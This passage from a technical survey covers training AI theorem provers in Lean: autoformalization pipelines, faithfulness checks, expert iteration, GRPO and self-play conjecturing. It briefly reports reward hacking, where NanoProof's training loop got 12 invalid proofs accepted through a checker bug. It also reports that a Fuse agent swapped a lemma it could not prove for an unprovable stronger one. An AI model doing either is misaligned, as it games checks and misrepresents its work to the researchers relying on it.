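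They repeated the process several times with the improved model and produced 8,066,621 proof examples. With 128 attempts per problem, the original model solved 27.5% of the miniF2F test problems. After training on Mathlib it solved 31.2%, and after training on proofs of the translated statements it solved 42.6%. The translated data had 13 times as many tokens as the Mathlib data, and its contest problems resemble those in miniF2F, so the comparison doesn't show that a translated statement is better training data than a Mathlib statement.

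Xin and colleagues ran two other experiments, which tested how the quality of the statements and the amount of data affect the results. In the first, they trained one model on proofs of high-graded statements and another on the same amount of low-graded ones. The models scored 42.6% and 38.1%, so the grading helped despite its strange criteria, though training on the low-graded statements was still much better than not training on any. In the second, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raised the test score from 24.2% to 37.7%, but a further 80-fold increase, to 8 million examples of the same kind, added only 2.5 points.

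### A pipeline from 2026

Recent pipelines have the same basic stages, with stronger models and more checks on meaning. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) are translating all 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's graduate textbook *Abstract Algebra*. Software first converts the scanned pages into text. Six AI systems then write a Lean version of each exercise with `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean checks whether it compiles, that is, whether Lean can interpret every symbol and type in it.

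GPT-5, with one try per exercise, produced something that compiled for 867 exercises (44.1%). OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which uses the same model but can read Lean's error messages and try again, did so for 1,877 (95.5%). For 1,857 of those, every part of the exercise compiled. All six systems failed on 60 exercises, mostly in the later chapters, where Mathlib lacks some of the definitions.

A file can compile without capturing the meaning of its exercise. For example, a statement whose conclusion is simply `True` compiles. Lee and colleagues checked for eleven such suspicious patterns and had Claude Opus 4.7 compare each file with its exercise. The model judged 51.2% of Codex's files faithful, 38.4% partly faithful, 5.8% unfaithful and 4.6% empty of content. Nobody has calibrated these judgments against experts, so they are mainly useful for comparing systems. Finally, one mathematician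 prepares each statement and another reviews it. So far 430 exercises have passed, but that number reflects how far the reviewers have got, not how many translations were good. The team found this stage by far the slowest.

Having two people review each statement is infeasible for a million statements, so larger pipelines check meaning automatically. One common method, which *FMC* (2025) adapts from LeanWorkbook, is to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare it with the original problem. If the two differ, the pipeline adds the difference to the prompt and tries again. OProofs, the largest collection in the table, takes informal problems from web pages and code repositories, translates them with a specialized model, and has provers try to prove the translated statements. It keeps only proofs that Lean accepts. This removes false statements unless their assumptions are contradictory,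 but trivial statements and provable mistranslations remain.

### Twenty statements from LeanWorkbook

LeanWorkbook has been a standard source of practice statements since 2024. Its problems come from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people discuss contest mathematics. Dong and Ma kept one formal statement for each informal one, which cut the collection from 140,000 pairs to 89,221. They used the remaining statements as their main training problems, and STP had proved 28.5% of them after 48 rounds of training.

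To find out what was wrong with the rest, they picked 20 unproved statements at random and examined them by hand. Sixteen were accurate translations, but only seven were provable. If that sample is typical, 7/20 or 35% of the unproved statements have proofs, and the highest possible success rate is about

28.5% + 71.5% × 0.35 ≈ 53.5%

Twenty statements is a small sample, and Dong and Ma give a 95% confidence interval of 38.7% to 68.5% for the share of statements that can be proved. Using the central estimate of 53.5%, STP's 28.5% amounts to about 53% of the provable statements. By the end of training, about two thirds of the attempts at unproved LeanWorkbook statements had no chance of success because the statements themselves could not be proved.

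The true ceiling may be lower still, because two of the seven "provable" statements are false in Lean. The first is that if a and b are different natural numbers and a + b divides a² + b², then ab + 4 is at most the fourth power of their greatest common divisor. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and for a = 0 and b = 1 the inequality becomes 4 ≤ 1. The second is that n divided by the n-th root of n! is less than (1 + 1/n)ⁿ. In the Lean version, the root is a power with exponent `1 / n`. Lean rounds a quotient of natural numbers down, so whenever n is above 1 the exponent is 0 and the root becomes 1. At n = 3 the inequality is then 3 < 64/27, which is false. With five provable statements instead of seven, the estimated ceiling is about 46%.

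Nine of the 13 statements that Dong and Ma marked as unprovable were accurate translations of incomplete or false text. People on a forum leave out what everyone in the discussion already knows. Several inequalities, for example, lack the assumption that a, b and c are positive. Another post, which says to "put" the cube root of x equal to a and then gives an equation to solve, was formalized as a claim that the equation holds for every positive x. Dong and Ma faulted the translation in the other four cases, though they blamed unclear source text for two of them. In one of the remaining two, xy became a new variable instead of x times y.

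So a faithful translation is not always a good practice problem. Adding the missing assumption that a, b and c are positive would depart from the post but produce a statement worth proving. Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to know whether a particular theorem is true than in training, where it is more important that a statement is provable and takes some work.

### How reliable translation has become

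Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested translation on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted an output if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. This rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases from a separate random sample.

In one try, GPT-5.2 got 19.8% of the statements accepted. An agent built on the same model, which could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages, got 87.2% to compile but only 57.7% accepted. Human reviewers checked all 67 outputs that compiled but failed the rule, and confirmed 54 as real errors. One exercise is to prove that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version didn't require the matrices to be invertible, and Mathlib defines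 the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

Access to error messages raised the share of outputs that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but outputs that failed the faithfulness test accounted for 22 of those points. An agent that edits a statement until the errors stop can easily change what the statement means.

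Newer models translate far better. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one try per statement and no tools. About 95% of their outputs compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model. It had accepted 20.7% of its own one-try translations. The 83.3% figure is probably too low. A review by two other AI systems, one of them running on Opus 5.5 itself, attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors, most of the others to mistakes by the judge, and the rest to faulty source statements. However, nobody reviewed the accepted outputs, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training because they are public.

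This creates a problem for pipelines that filter statements with a judge. Suppose a fraction e of the compiling translations are wrong, and that the judge rejects a fraction f of the good ones and accepts a fraction m of the bad ones. The share of rejected translations that are really wrong is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

With f = m = 10%, 79% of the statements the filter removes are wrong if 30% of all the translations are wrong, but only 8% are if 1% of all the translations are wrong. So as the translations improve, a filter that used to remove mostly wrong statements can end up removing mostly good ones, even though the judge is as accurate as before.

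Formal tests can replace the judge when a correct Lean version already exists, because a program can try to prove that each version implies the other. *AIProver* (2026) reports 16,570 compiling translations of Mathlib statements, of which 12,500 passed such a test. An AI judge accepted 83.0%, compared with 75.5% for the formal test, and the two disagreed on 4,033 translations. The formal test can also be wrong, since it can miss an equivalence that is hard to prove. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar test to 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same statements, and the result was inconclusive for 70 pairs.

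Translating whole proofs faithfully is harder than translating statements. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed a number, a symbol or a step in informal proofs and had seven models formalize the altered proofs. The models often restored the original content, much as Codex repaired faulty drafts in DSP. This is harmless, or even helpful, for producing training data, but it hides mistakes when the goal is to check somebody's proof.

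Human review of statements matters most in research mathematics, where there is often no reference version to compare with. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that lets mathematicians watch AI agents formalize a paper and correct them along the way. Much of the work on a Lean proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which says that a compact set in space containing a unit segment in every direction must have dimension three, was done in this application. The most important human corrections were to statements. One agent that couldn't prove a lemma replaced it with a stronger one that was not provable. People also found an assumption that nothing could satisfy. The team then told its AI reviewers to look for counterexamples and impossible assumptions first.

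By September 2026, unsupervised agents had become more effective than agents guided by people, and one researcher finished the Kakeya proof in two weeks by directing Claude models outside Fuse. The released project has about 650,000 lines of Lean. Agents can now write formal proofs faster than people can read them, so such projects are short of people to check that the statements are the right ones.

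### Making variants of existing statements

Another way to get more statements is to alter existing ones. Leang and colleagues began with about 800,000 examples that Lean had verified. They had translated some of the problems themselves and simplified many of those that failed. To do this, they gave a language model the type of error that had caused the failure, such as an unsolved goal or a made-up theorem name, and the model wrote an easier version that avoided the difficulty. This raised the translation stage's success rate by a relative 30% and supplied the easy problems for the start of training.

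They then had a model write five variants of each verified statement: a simpler version, a more general one, a related lemma, one step of the proof as a separate problem, and a rewording. Their own prover wrote one proof for each variant. Running Lean on all of these proofs would have taken more computation than any other step, so they checked only that each proof referred to the right statement. With verified proofs from an earlier stage, the collection came to about 2 million examples.

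Lean accepted 87.8% of 2,000 randomly sampled examples from this set, so roughly one in eight contains a faulty proof. The high acceptance rate suggests that the variants are mostly easy for the prover, which made only one attempt at each. Elsewhere in training, Leang and colleagues used a rule that would exclude problems a model solves this often as too easy.

They applied similar changes to the miniF2F test problems to see whether provers had learned more than the original wording. With 32 attempts per problem, all the provers they tested did worse on the variants. Their 4-billion-parameter model fell from 86.1% to 83.2%, and their 32-billion-parameter model from 89.8% to 85.0%. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a competing model that had not trained on their variants, fell from 88.1% to 83.6%. Their smaller model fell less than Goedel-Prover-V2 and their larger one slightly more, so these results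 are only weak evidence that training on variants makes a prover more robust.

Variants are also limited by the collection they come from, since rewording a high-school inequality only produces another one. STP has the model write new statements throughout training and favors those that the current prover can barely prove.

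## Training a prover on its own verified proofs

The simplest way to learn from a collection of unproved statements is *expert iteration*. It starts with a model that can already prove some of them and repeats these steps:

1. Sample one or more proofs of each statement from the model.
2. Run the proof assistant on every attempt.
3. Keep the accepted proofs and add them to those from earlier rounds.
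4. Remove duplicates.
5. Fine-tune the model on the collection, that is, train it further on these examples.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new model.

If this works, each round improves the model a little, and the next round yields proofs of slightly harder statements, without a person having to write any of the proofs. The model proves easy statements the same way round after round, and step 4 keeps these repeated proofs from making up most of the training data.

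### GPT-f and statement curriculum learning

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, ran an early version of this loop with GPT-f in Metamath. Their statements came from Metamath's library and already had human proofs, so the model's proofs were extra training examples. Their main model had about 700 million parameters. Two rounds of retraining on its own proofs raised the share of held-out theorems it proved only slightly, from 42.6% to 43.2%.

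The share reached 47.2% when the model also learned to predict whether a goal could be proved, and the search used these predictions to choose which goal to work on next. Every search produces many proved and unproved goals, so the model can learn this second task from failures as well as successes. Sampling proofs for the whole training set took about 20,000 GPU-hours per round.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2023) moved the loop to Lean. In each round, the model searched once for a proof of each of about 25,000 Mathlib statements. The share it proved rose from 67.8% in the first round to 76.0% in the ninth, and the proofs became shorter on average. By then the model had generated more than 90% of its training data. On held-out Mathlib theorems, its success rate with one search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

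They then tested whether the loop could learn to solve problems that the model could not solve at the start. A program generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, to a depth between 0 and 6. The model received proofs of 100 other inequalities of depth 1, but none of greater depth. Expert iteration eventually proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at depth 6, while a comparison run that kept sampling from the same model without retraining it proved none.

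For miniF2F, the team formalized 327 textbook and contest problems by hand, and the loop proved 100 of them. With 64 searches per problem, the full training run raised the miniF2F test score from 33.6% to 36.6%, a gain of about seven problems. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* reports that the run took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one A100, a data-center GPU.

### Thor and translated statements

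Writing statements by hand doesn't scale, so *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) used machine-translated statements. The prover was Thor, a language model that writes Isabelle proofs step by step and can call Sledgehammer. In the human proofs used to train Thor, a special marker replaced every step that called certain built-in provers. When Thor produces this marker in a new proof, Isabelle runs Sledgehammer at that point.

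Codex translated 3,908 problems from the MATH dataset, and 3,363 of the translations were well-formed Isabelle. Thor proved 782 of these in the first round and, after training on those proofs, 1,011 in the second. Its success rate on the 244 miniF2F test problems rose from 29.9% to 34.0% and then to 35.2%. Current provers solve well over 80%, but this was the first clear gain from training on translated statements.

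Most of the translations were probably wrong, since only 38 of 150 in a separate sample were perfect, but Thor could still learn from the proofs.

*Thor* (2022) reports that adding Sledgehammer to a plain language model had already raised its score by 5.7 points, to 29.9%. Polu's team had gained about as much from expert iteration, but with far more computing. The later result shows that the two gains can be combined.

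### Lean-STaR: a thought before each tactic

The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method from 2022, applies the same loop to ordinary text. The model writes out its reasoning before answering a question, then trains on that reasoning if the answer is correct. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) brought this to Lean by having the model write a short thought in English before each tactic.

Formal libraries contain tactics but not the thinking behind them, so there were no such thoughts to learn from. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goals at some point in a Mathlib proof, along with the tactic that the human author had used next, and asked for a thought that could have led to it. This produced about 52,000 thoughts. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them and then ran two rounds of expert iteration, in which the model wrote both the thoughts and the tactics. With 32 attempts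 per problem, the miniF2F test scores were as follows:

| Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on tactics only | 29.5% | 72 |
| Trained on GPT-4's thoughts | 32.8% | 80 |
| After one round of expert iteration | 34.0% | 83 |
| After two rounds | 34.8% | 85 |

GPT-4's thoughts helped the model solve eight more problems, and training on its own proofs added another five. So more than half of the gain came from a stronger model rather than from self-teaching. The appendix of *Lean-STaR* reports that the first round of expert iteration yielded 32,231 steps with thoughts and took about four days on eight A100s.

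Lean checks the tactics but not the thoughts, so false thoughts can end up in the training data. In one of the paper's examples, a thought contains a calculation error, but the proof is correct because the tactic `nlinarith` does the calculation itself.

### Learning from failed attempts with GRPO

Expert iteration throws failed attempts away. *Reinforcement learning* covers a wider range of methods that adjust a model to earn a higher reward, and many of them also use failed attempts. In theorem proving, the reward is usually 1 if the proof assistant accepts the proof and 0 otherwise.

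A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same problem, with rewards r₁ to r_G. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

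*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used groups of 32 attempts to train a Lean prover. If one attempt in a group succeeds, the mean reward is 1/32 ≈ 0.031 and the standard deviation is √(1/32 · 31/32) ≈ 0.174. The successful attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174 ≈ 5.57, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.031)/0.174 ≈ −0.18. The success therefore gets a strong push upward, and the 31 failures share an equally large push downward.

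If all 32 attempts fail or all 32 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

| Successes out of 32 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 5.57 | −0.18 |
| 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | 0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

GRPO also limits how far one update can go. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Training maximizes the average over the group of

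min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ)

where "clip" means that values outside the given range move to its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, a typical value, a successful attempt stops having any effect once it is 20% more likely than before. A further term penalizes the model for drifting too far from where it started.

### Why the loop stalls

Even if a model can solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 97% of groups of 32 attempts at it will contain no success. Success is much rarer on harder problems. Dong and Ma measured the rate at one point in STP's training in Isabelle, when the model had proved 11.4% of the LeanWorkbook statements. Of about 2.5 million attempts at the roughly 79,000 remaining statements, 131 were correct.

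That is one success in about 19,000 attempts. Even if each success proved a different statement, fewer than 0.2% of the statements were proved. Fine-tuning on 131 more proofs barely changes the model, so the next round has about the same success rate. GRPO would do no better, because every advantage would be 0 in more than 99.8% of the groups.

The figure might be better in another experiment, because Dong and Ma had switched off Sledgehammer and other powerful tactics to save computing time, and because many LeanWorkbook statements have no proof. If 35% of the remaining statements were provable, as their hand-checked sample from the Lean run suggests, the model still found proofs for fewer than one in 200 of the provable ones.

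In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran into the same problem with tree search in Lean. They used 21,364 CPU-days on a version of LeanWorkbook with about 82,000 statements.

| Outcome | Statements | CPU-days | Average per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved or disproved | 14,075 (17.0%) | 331 (1.5%) | 34 minutes |
| Neither | 68,200 (83.0%) | 21,033 (98.5%) | 7.4 hours |

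98.5% of the computing time went into statements that the model neither proved nor disproved. The number of harder statements it did solve fell roughly exponentially as the required search time grew. Getting more proofs by searching for longer therefore takes a lot of computing time, which is why Dong and Ma have the model write new problems instead.

### Practical choices

Most of the computing time in these loops goes to generating attempts. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) reports that making 16 attempts at each of 1.78 million statements took six hours on 64 H100 GPUs. One pass of training on the resulting proofs took 12 hours on four of these GPUs, an eighth of the GPU time. Dong and Ma, who sampled 32 proofs per statement, spent at least three quarters of their computing time on generation.

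It therefore helps to choose carefully which statements to attempt. Wu and colleagues first spent at most 50 seconds on each statement. They removed the ones the model had proved or disproved, retrained it, and raised the time limit round by round to an hour. They also trained a second model, a *critic*, to estimate how promising a set of goals was. Eventually they searched only the half of the remaining statements that the critic rated most likely to be solvable.

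Dong and Ma train on a proof only if fewer than half of the attempts at its statement succeeded, which filters out easy statements. They also divide the weight of each proof by the number of proofs found for the same statement, so that a statement with 20 proofs doesn't count 20 times as much as a statement with one. The Goedel-Prover run kept one randomly chosen proof per statement, and Lin and colleagues kept up to three.

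Dropping solved statements entirely seems to be a mistake. Dong and Ma compared two versions of expert iteration, one that attempted only unproved statements and another that attempted all statements and trained on at most 16 proofs of each. The second did better. They suggest that the first version finds so few new proofs per round that the model hardly changes.

Short proofs are usually better training examples, since proofs found by sampling often contain useless steps. Dong and Ma multiply the weight of a proof of length L by e^(−0.001L), so the weight halves about every 700 units of length. In Lean, they also give less weight to proofs that take long to check. Without this penalty, checking the proofs took twice as long as generating them.

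Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, shorten the proofs directly. Their program tries to remove each tactic in turn and keeps the shorter version if it still works. In one run this simplified 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. One proof of a factorization over the complex numbers shrank from 30 tactics to three:

```
theorem factorization (x : ℂ) :
    x ^ 2 + 49 =
      (x + 7 * Complex.I) * (x + -7 * Complex.I) := by
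  rw [← sub_eq_zero]
  ring_nf
  norm_num
```

The first tactic moves everything to one side, and the next two simplify the result to 0 = 0. The other 27 tactics in the long version mostly rearranged terms needlessly, and a model trained on that version would have learned to do the same.

In each round, Polu and colleagues went back to the base model and fine-tuned it for a single pass over all the proofs collected so far, as did the team behind the Thor experiment. The Goedel-Prover team also restarted from the base model, but trained it for one or two passes. Restarting limits overfitting, in which a model partly memorizes its training examples. Polu and Sutskever had found that overfitting did little harm in a single round of training but badly damaged the repeated training loop. They suspected that an overconfident model explores less, so it finds fewer new proofs to learn from.

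Dong and Ma instead continue from the latest model, training it on proofs from the last three rounds. This saves work, but the model can forget older skills, so they periodically retrain the base model on all the correct proofs so far, and do this once more at the end.

### What a small system costs

NanoProof, a tree-search prover for Lean with one billion parameters, is a useful example because Kripner and Straka released everything needed to rebuild it. They trained it from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. This took 16 hours on four A100s. Reinforcement learning ran for 45 hours on four AMD MI250 accelerators, using about 97,000 translated competition problems.

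The loop focused on problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. After a few initial attempts at a theorem, it selected that theorem less often if the model had never proved it, had proved it several times in a row, or had found a one-tactic proof.

With 16 searches per problem, NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems. Kripner and Straka estimate the total computation at 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Two earlier systems of the same type scored lower and used more computation: ABEL used about 7 times as much as NanoProof, and HyperTree Proof Search about 90 times as much. The reinforcement learning stage of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's olympiad system, used about 17,000 times as much as NanoProof. These are rough estimates based on hardware speed, and NanoProof's total leaves out the computation used to translate the practice problems, which came from an existing dataset.

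Much stronger open provers, such as Goedel-Prover-V2, start from large general-purpose language models. Kripner and Straka estimate that for one such prover, BFS-Prover, training the underlying model alone took about 2,000 times as much computation as all of NanoProof.

A model trained against a checker can also learn to exploit the checker's bugs. The program that connected NanoProof to Lean had a bug that made it accept 12 of the model's proofs of miniF2F validation problems, though Lean itself rejects those proofs. Giving such a proof a reward of 1 would teach the model to produce more like it, so Kripner and Straka fixed the check and verified the final proofs directly in Lean.

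### New proofs or likelier ones

Reinforcement learning usually raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that it mostly doesn't. In its experiments on mathematics and programming, the base model could already produce the solutions that the trained models found. Reinforcement learning often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, but training on a stronger model's outputs could widen it.

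He et al. found a similar pattern in formal proving. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, mostly from LeanWorkbook, and tested it on 200 others. The trained model did clearly better than the original with 1 to 16 attempts per problem, but worse with several hundred.

Training can improve either pass@1 or pass@512 while barely changing the other. Suppose an update makes correct proofs 20% more likely. For a problem the model solves in half its attempts, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 stays at practically 100%. For a problem it solves on average once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. To improve pass@512, training has to make rare correct proofs more likely.

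When He and colleagues compared the correct proofs within each group, they found that GRPO training had usually raised the probability of the most likely ones and almost never that of the rarest. Nothing in the GRPO formula favors likely proofs, so they suspect that the bias comes from how the optimizer updates the model.

Their remedy is to reduce the reward for correct proofs that the model was already likely to write. The most likely attempt in a group gets a reward of about 0.75 if it is correct, and the least likely gets almost the full 1. Making several updates on each batch of attempts also helps, because the most likely proofs soon reach the 20% limit and later updates then act on the rarer ones.

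During one pass over the training problems, with 32 attempts at each, the untrained model solved 7,707 and the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860. Combining the two changes raised this to 8,065. In a larger run, the new recipe raised pass@128 on the held-out problems from 83.1% to 88.8%, but the gain on miniF2F was smaller, from 49.2% to 50.6%. So at least part of the narrowing comes from a fixable flaw in the training method.

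Expert iteration may have a similar weakness because it trains only on successes. *CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments in which training only by reinforcing correct attempts reduced the variety of a model's solutions, while training only by penalizing wrong ones improved pass@k across the whole range of k.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about informal mathematics. In a small test of a 14-billion-parameter model, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found gains of 2 to 5 points with up to 16 attempts and a loss with 64. It concluded that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model without expanding what it can do. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count in which problems that only the trained model solved made up just 0–1% of two benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts. It reports one explanation, that rare successes on hard problems often don't appear in a small group of attempts, so training can't reinforce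 them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do as an open question.

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained three small models either to favor answers to which they already gave high probability or to earn a reward for correct answers. The first method was unstable and gave limited gains, while rewards gave larger and more reliable ones. This shows that the reward adds information that the model's own confidence lacks, but not that the trained models can solve problems the originals could never solve.

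The other reply bears more directly on proofs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at small steps it can already do, until it can chain them into solutions it didn't produce before. If a proof has five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will write the whole proof once in 100,000 attempts on average. If training on easier problems raises each step to 80%, it will succeed about a third of the time, so the proof is new for practical purposes even though training only made each step more likely.

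This describes the depth-6 inequalities well, which Polu's team's model proved only after retraining. The team ran only a handful of searches per inequality, so the original model might have found a proof eventually. But the easier inequalities let the model train on the individual steps. He et al., by contrast, made a single pass over problems that an earlier prover had mostly already solved. The two results are compatible because training on a fixed set of problems mainly makes the model more reliable on them, while learning to solve harder ones takes a supply of problems that get gradually harder.

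## How the Self-play Theorem Prover writes its own practice problems

STP adds a second role, the *conjecturer*, to expert iteration to supply the prover with problems it can only just solve. In this role, the model writes new formal statements, called *conjectures*, some of which are false. As the prover, the same model attempts both the conjectures and the unproved statements in an existing dataset, and it trains on its accepted proofs as before. The conjecturer learns from the conjectures that the prover proved in only a few of its attempts.

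Before the first round, Dong and Ma train the model to write conjectures. They search the files of a proof library for a lemma followed by two theorems whose proofs both use it. The model receives the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, and it trains on writing the statement of the second theorem. The prompt labels the first theorem "easy" and the second "hard".

### One round of training

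Each round has five steps:

1. The program collects *seeds*, which are dataset statements that the model has already proved, along with their proofs. Lean reports which lemmas each proof uses, and the program makes one prompt for each pair of seed and lemma.
2. The model writes conjectures from these prompts. The program keeps a random selection of them, at most as many as there are unproved statements in the dataset.
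3. The model writes 32 proofs for every conjecture in the selection and every unproved statement.
4. Lean checks the proofs.
5. The program selects training examples for both roles and updates the model.

The limit in step 2 keeps conjectures to at most half of the prover's attempts. A few lemmas, such as the fact that squares are never negative, appear in so many proofs that they would dominate the prompts, so the program allows each lemma in at most 10% of the prompts. For about half of the proofs, the program also adds a prompt whose lemma is the trivial statement `True`, so that the lemma does not constrain what the model writes.

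### Which conjectures count as good ones

The *pass rate* of a conjecture is the share of its 32 proofs that Lean accepts. The conjecturer trains on a conjecture only if it meets three conditions:

- The pass rate is above 0 and at most 1/4, which means between 1 and 8 accepted proofs.
- An accepted proof uses the lemma from the prompt. This keeps the conjecture related to its seed.
- The conjecture is not among the 20% with the lowest elegance ratio, out of those that meet the other two conditions.

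The elegance ratio of a conjecture c is

E(c) = (length of the shortest accepted proof of c) / (length of c)

A long statement with a short proof has a low ratio, which suggests that the statement is cluttered and not deep.

The prover's limit is looser: a pass rate below 1/2, for conjectures and dataset statements alike. Here is what happens to four conjectures with different numbers of accepted proofs:

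| Accepted proofs | Pass rate | Trains the conjecturer? | Trains the prover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0% | No | No, as there is no proof |
| 3 of 32 | 9.4% | Yes, if it meets the other two conditions | Yes |
| 12 of 32 | 37.5% | No, too easy | Yes |
| 20 of 32 | 62.5% | No, too easy | No, too easy |

When Dong and Ma retrain the original model at the end, they apply the limit of 1/4 to the proofs as well, so they exclude the conjecture with 12 accepted proofs too.

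A pass rate from 32 attempts is only a rough measure of difficulty. If the prover has a 1% chance of proving a conjecture on each attempt, the probability that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28%. So the program counts about 28% of such conjectures as good examples and discards the rest, just as it discards false ones.

### Reweighting toward the unproved statements

In early experiments, the conjectures became less varied after several rounds. Most were about algebraic manipulation, even when the seeds included number theory. Dong and Ma attribute this partly to the many inequalities in LeanWorkbook. A reward that judges each conjecture separately can't prevent the problem, since the model can do well by repeating one kind of conjecture. They therefore also give the selected conjectures weights that depend on the whole group.

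Let Q be the distribution that gives each of the m unproved statements the same weight, 1/m. The aim is to find weights P for the selected conjectures that bring them as close as possible to Q. The measure of closeness is the *Wasserstein distance*, the lowest total cost of moving the weight from the conjectures onto the statements:

W(P, Q) = min over μ of Σ μ(x, y) · d(x, y)

Here μ(x, y) is the amount of weight that moves from conjecture x to statement y. The amounts leaving x must add up to P(x), and those arriving at y must add up to 1/m. The term d(x, y) is low when x and y are similar. It is the negative cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that the current model uses to represent the two texts internally.

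Since P can be anything, the cheapest plan is for each statement to draw all its weight from the conjecture most similar to it. The solution is therefore

P(x) = (number of unproved statements whose most similar conjecture is x) / m

In effect, each unproved statement adds one unit of weight to a conjecture that resembles it. Suppose the program has selected four conjectures about inequalities and one about divisibility, and the unproved statements are five inequalities and five divisibility problems. The divisibility conjecture gets five of the ten units, so it makes up half of the conjecturer's training data. Without reweighting, it would make up a fifth.

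The implementation differs from this formula in two ways. A conjecture gets no more votes once its weight exceeds three times the average, because very large weights can make training unstable. In the second half of the Lean run, each unproved problem from the validation sets of miniF2F and ProofNet also added one vote to each of the 128 conjectures most similar to it. This pushed the conjecturer strongly toward writing problems like those in the benchmarks.

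### A seed and its conjecture

This pair comes from the last round of the Lean run, with the seed first and the conjecture second:

```
theorem lean_workbook_36081 (x : ℝ)
    (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2

theorem lean_workbook_36081' (x : ℝ)
    (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
    ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 1 → (1 + x)^(2*n) ≥ 1 + x^n
```

The seed follows from multiplying out the right-hand side, which gives 1 + 2x + x². The conjecture replaces the fixed exponent with any positive whole number n, so expanding a single square no longer proves it. One proof uses Bernoulli's inequality to get (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + 2nx ≥ 1 + x, and then uses the fact that xⁿ ≤ x when x is between 0 and 1. For n = 1, the conjecture becomes (1 + x)² ≥ 1 + x, which is slightly stronger than the seed.

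The other published examples are less natural, even though Dong and Ma chose them by hand. One seed is the fact that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1. The model turned this into the claim that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1, although the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma call this conjecture unusual but suggest it may help the model connect algebra with number theory. Another conjecture generalizes the sum of a geometric series from the constant √5/4 to any a with 0 < a ≤ 1. It holds for every real number a, so the restriction on a is unnecessary.

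### The Lean run and its two comparisons

The Lean run started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT and lasted 48 rounds. The model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, totaling 51.3 billion tokens. It proved 28.5% of the LeanWorkbook statements at least once, and many of the others cannot be proved.

The previous best result on LeanWorkbook was 13.2%, which Wu's team achieved with tree search. STP more than doubled it, but this comparison is weak evidence of how much conjectures help, because the two systems started from different models, searched for proofs in different ways and used different amounts of computation.

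A comparison with expert iteration at an equal number of sampled proofs is more informative. Both methods started from the same model. In each round, expert iteration made 64 attempts at every unproved statement, while STP made 32 and used the rest on conjectures. STP still proved clearly more of the dataset, though Dong and Ma report the results only as curves. The main plot shows the weaker of their two versions of expert iteration, but STP also beats the stronger one in the appendix. Writing the conjectures added little computation, because the model wrote more than 60 proofs for each one.

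The next table gives benchmark scores with 128 and 3,200 attempts per problem.

| Model | miniF2F, 128 | miniF2F, 3,200 | ProofNet, 128 | ProofNet, 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 53.3% | 15.9% | 21.0% |
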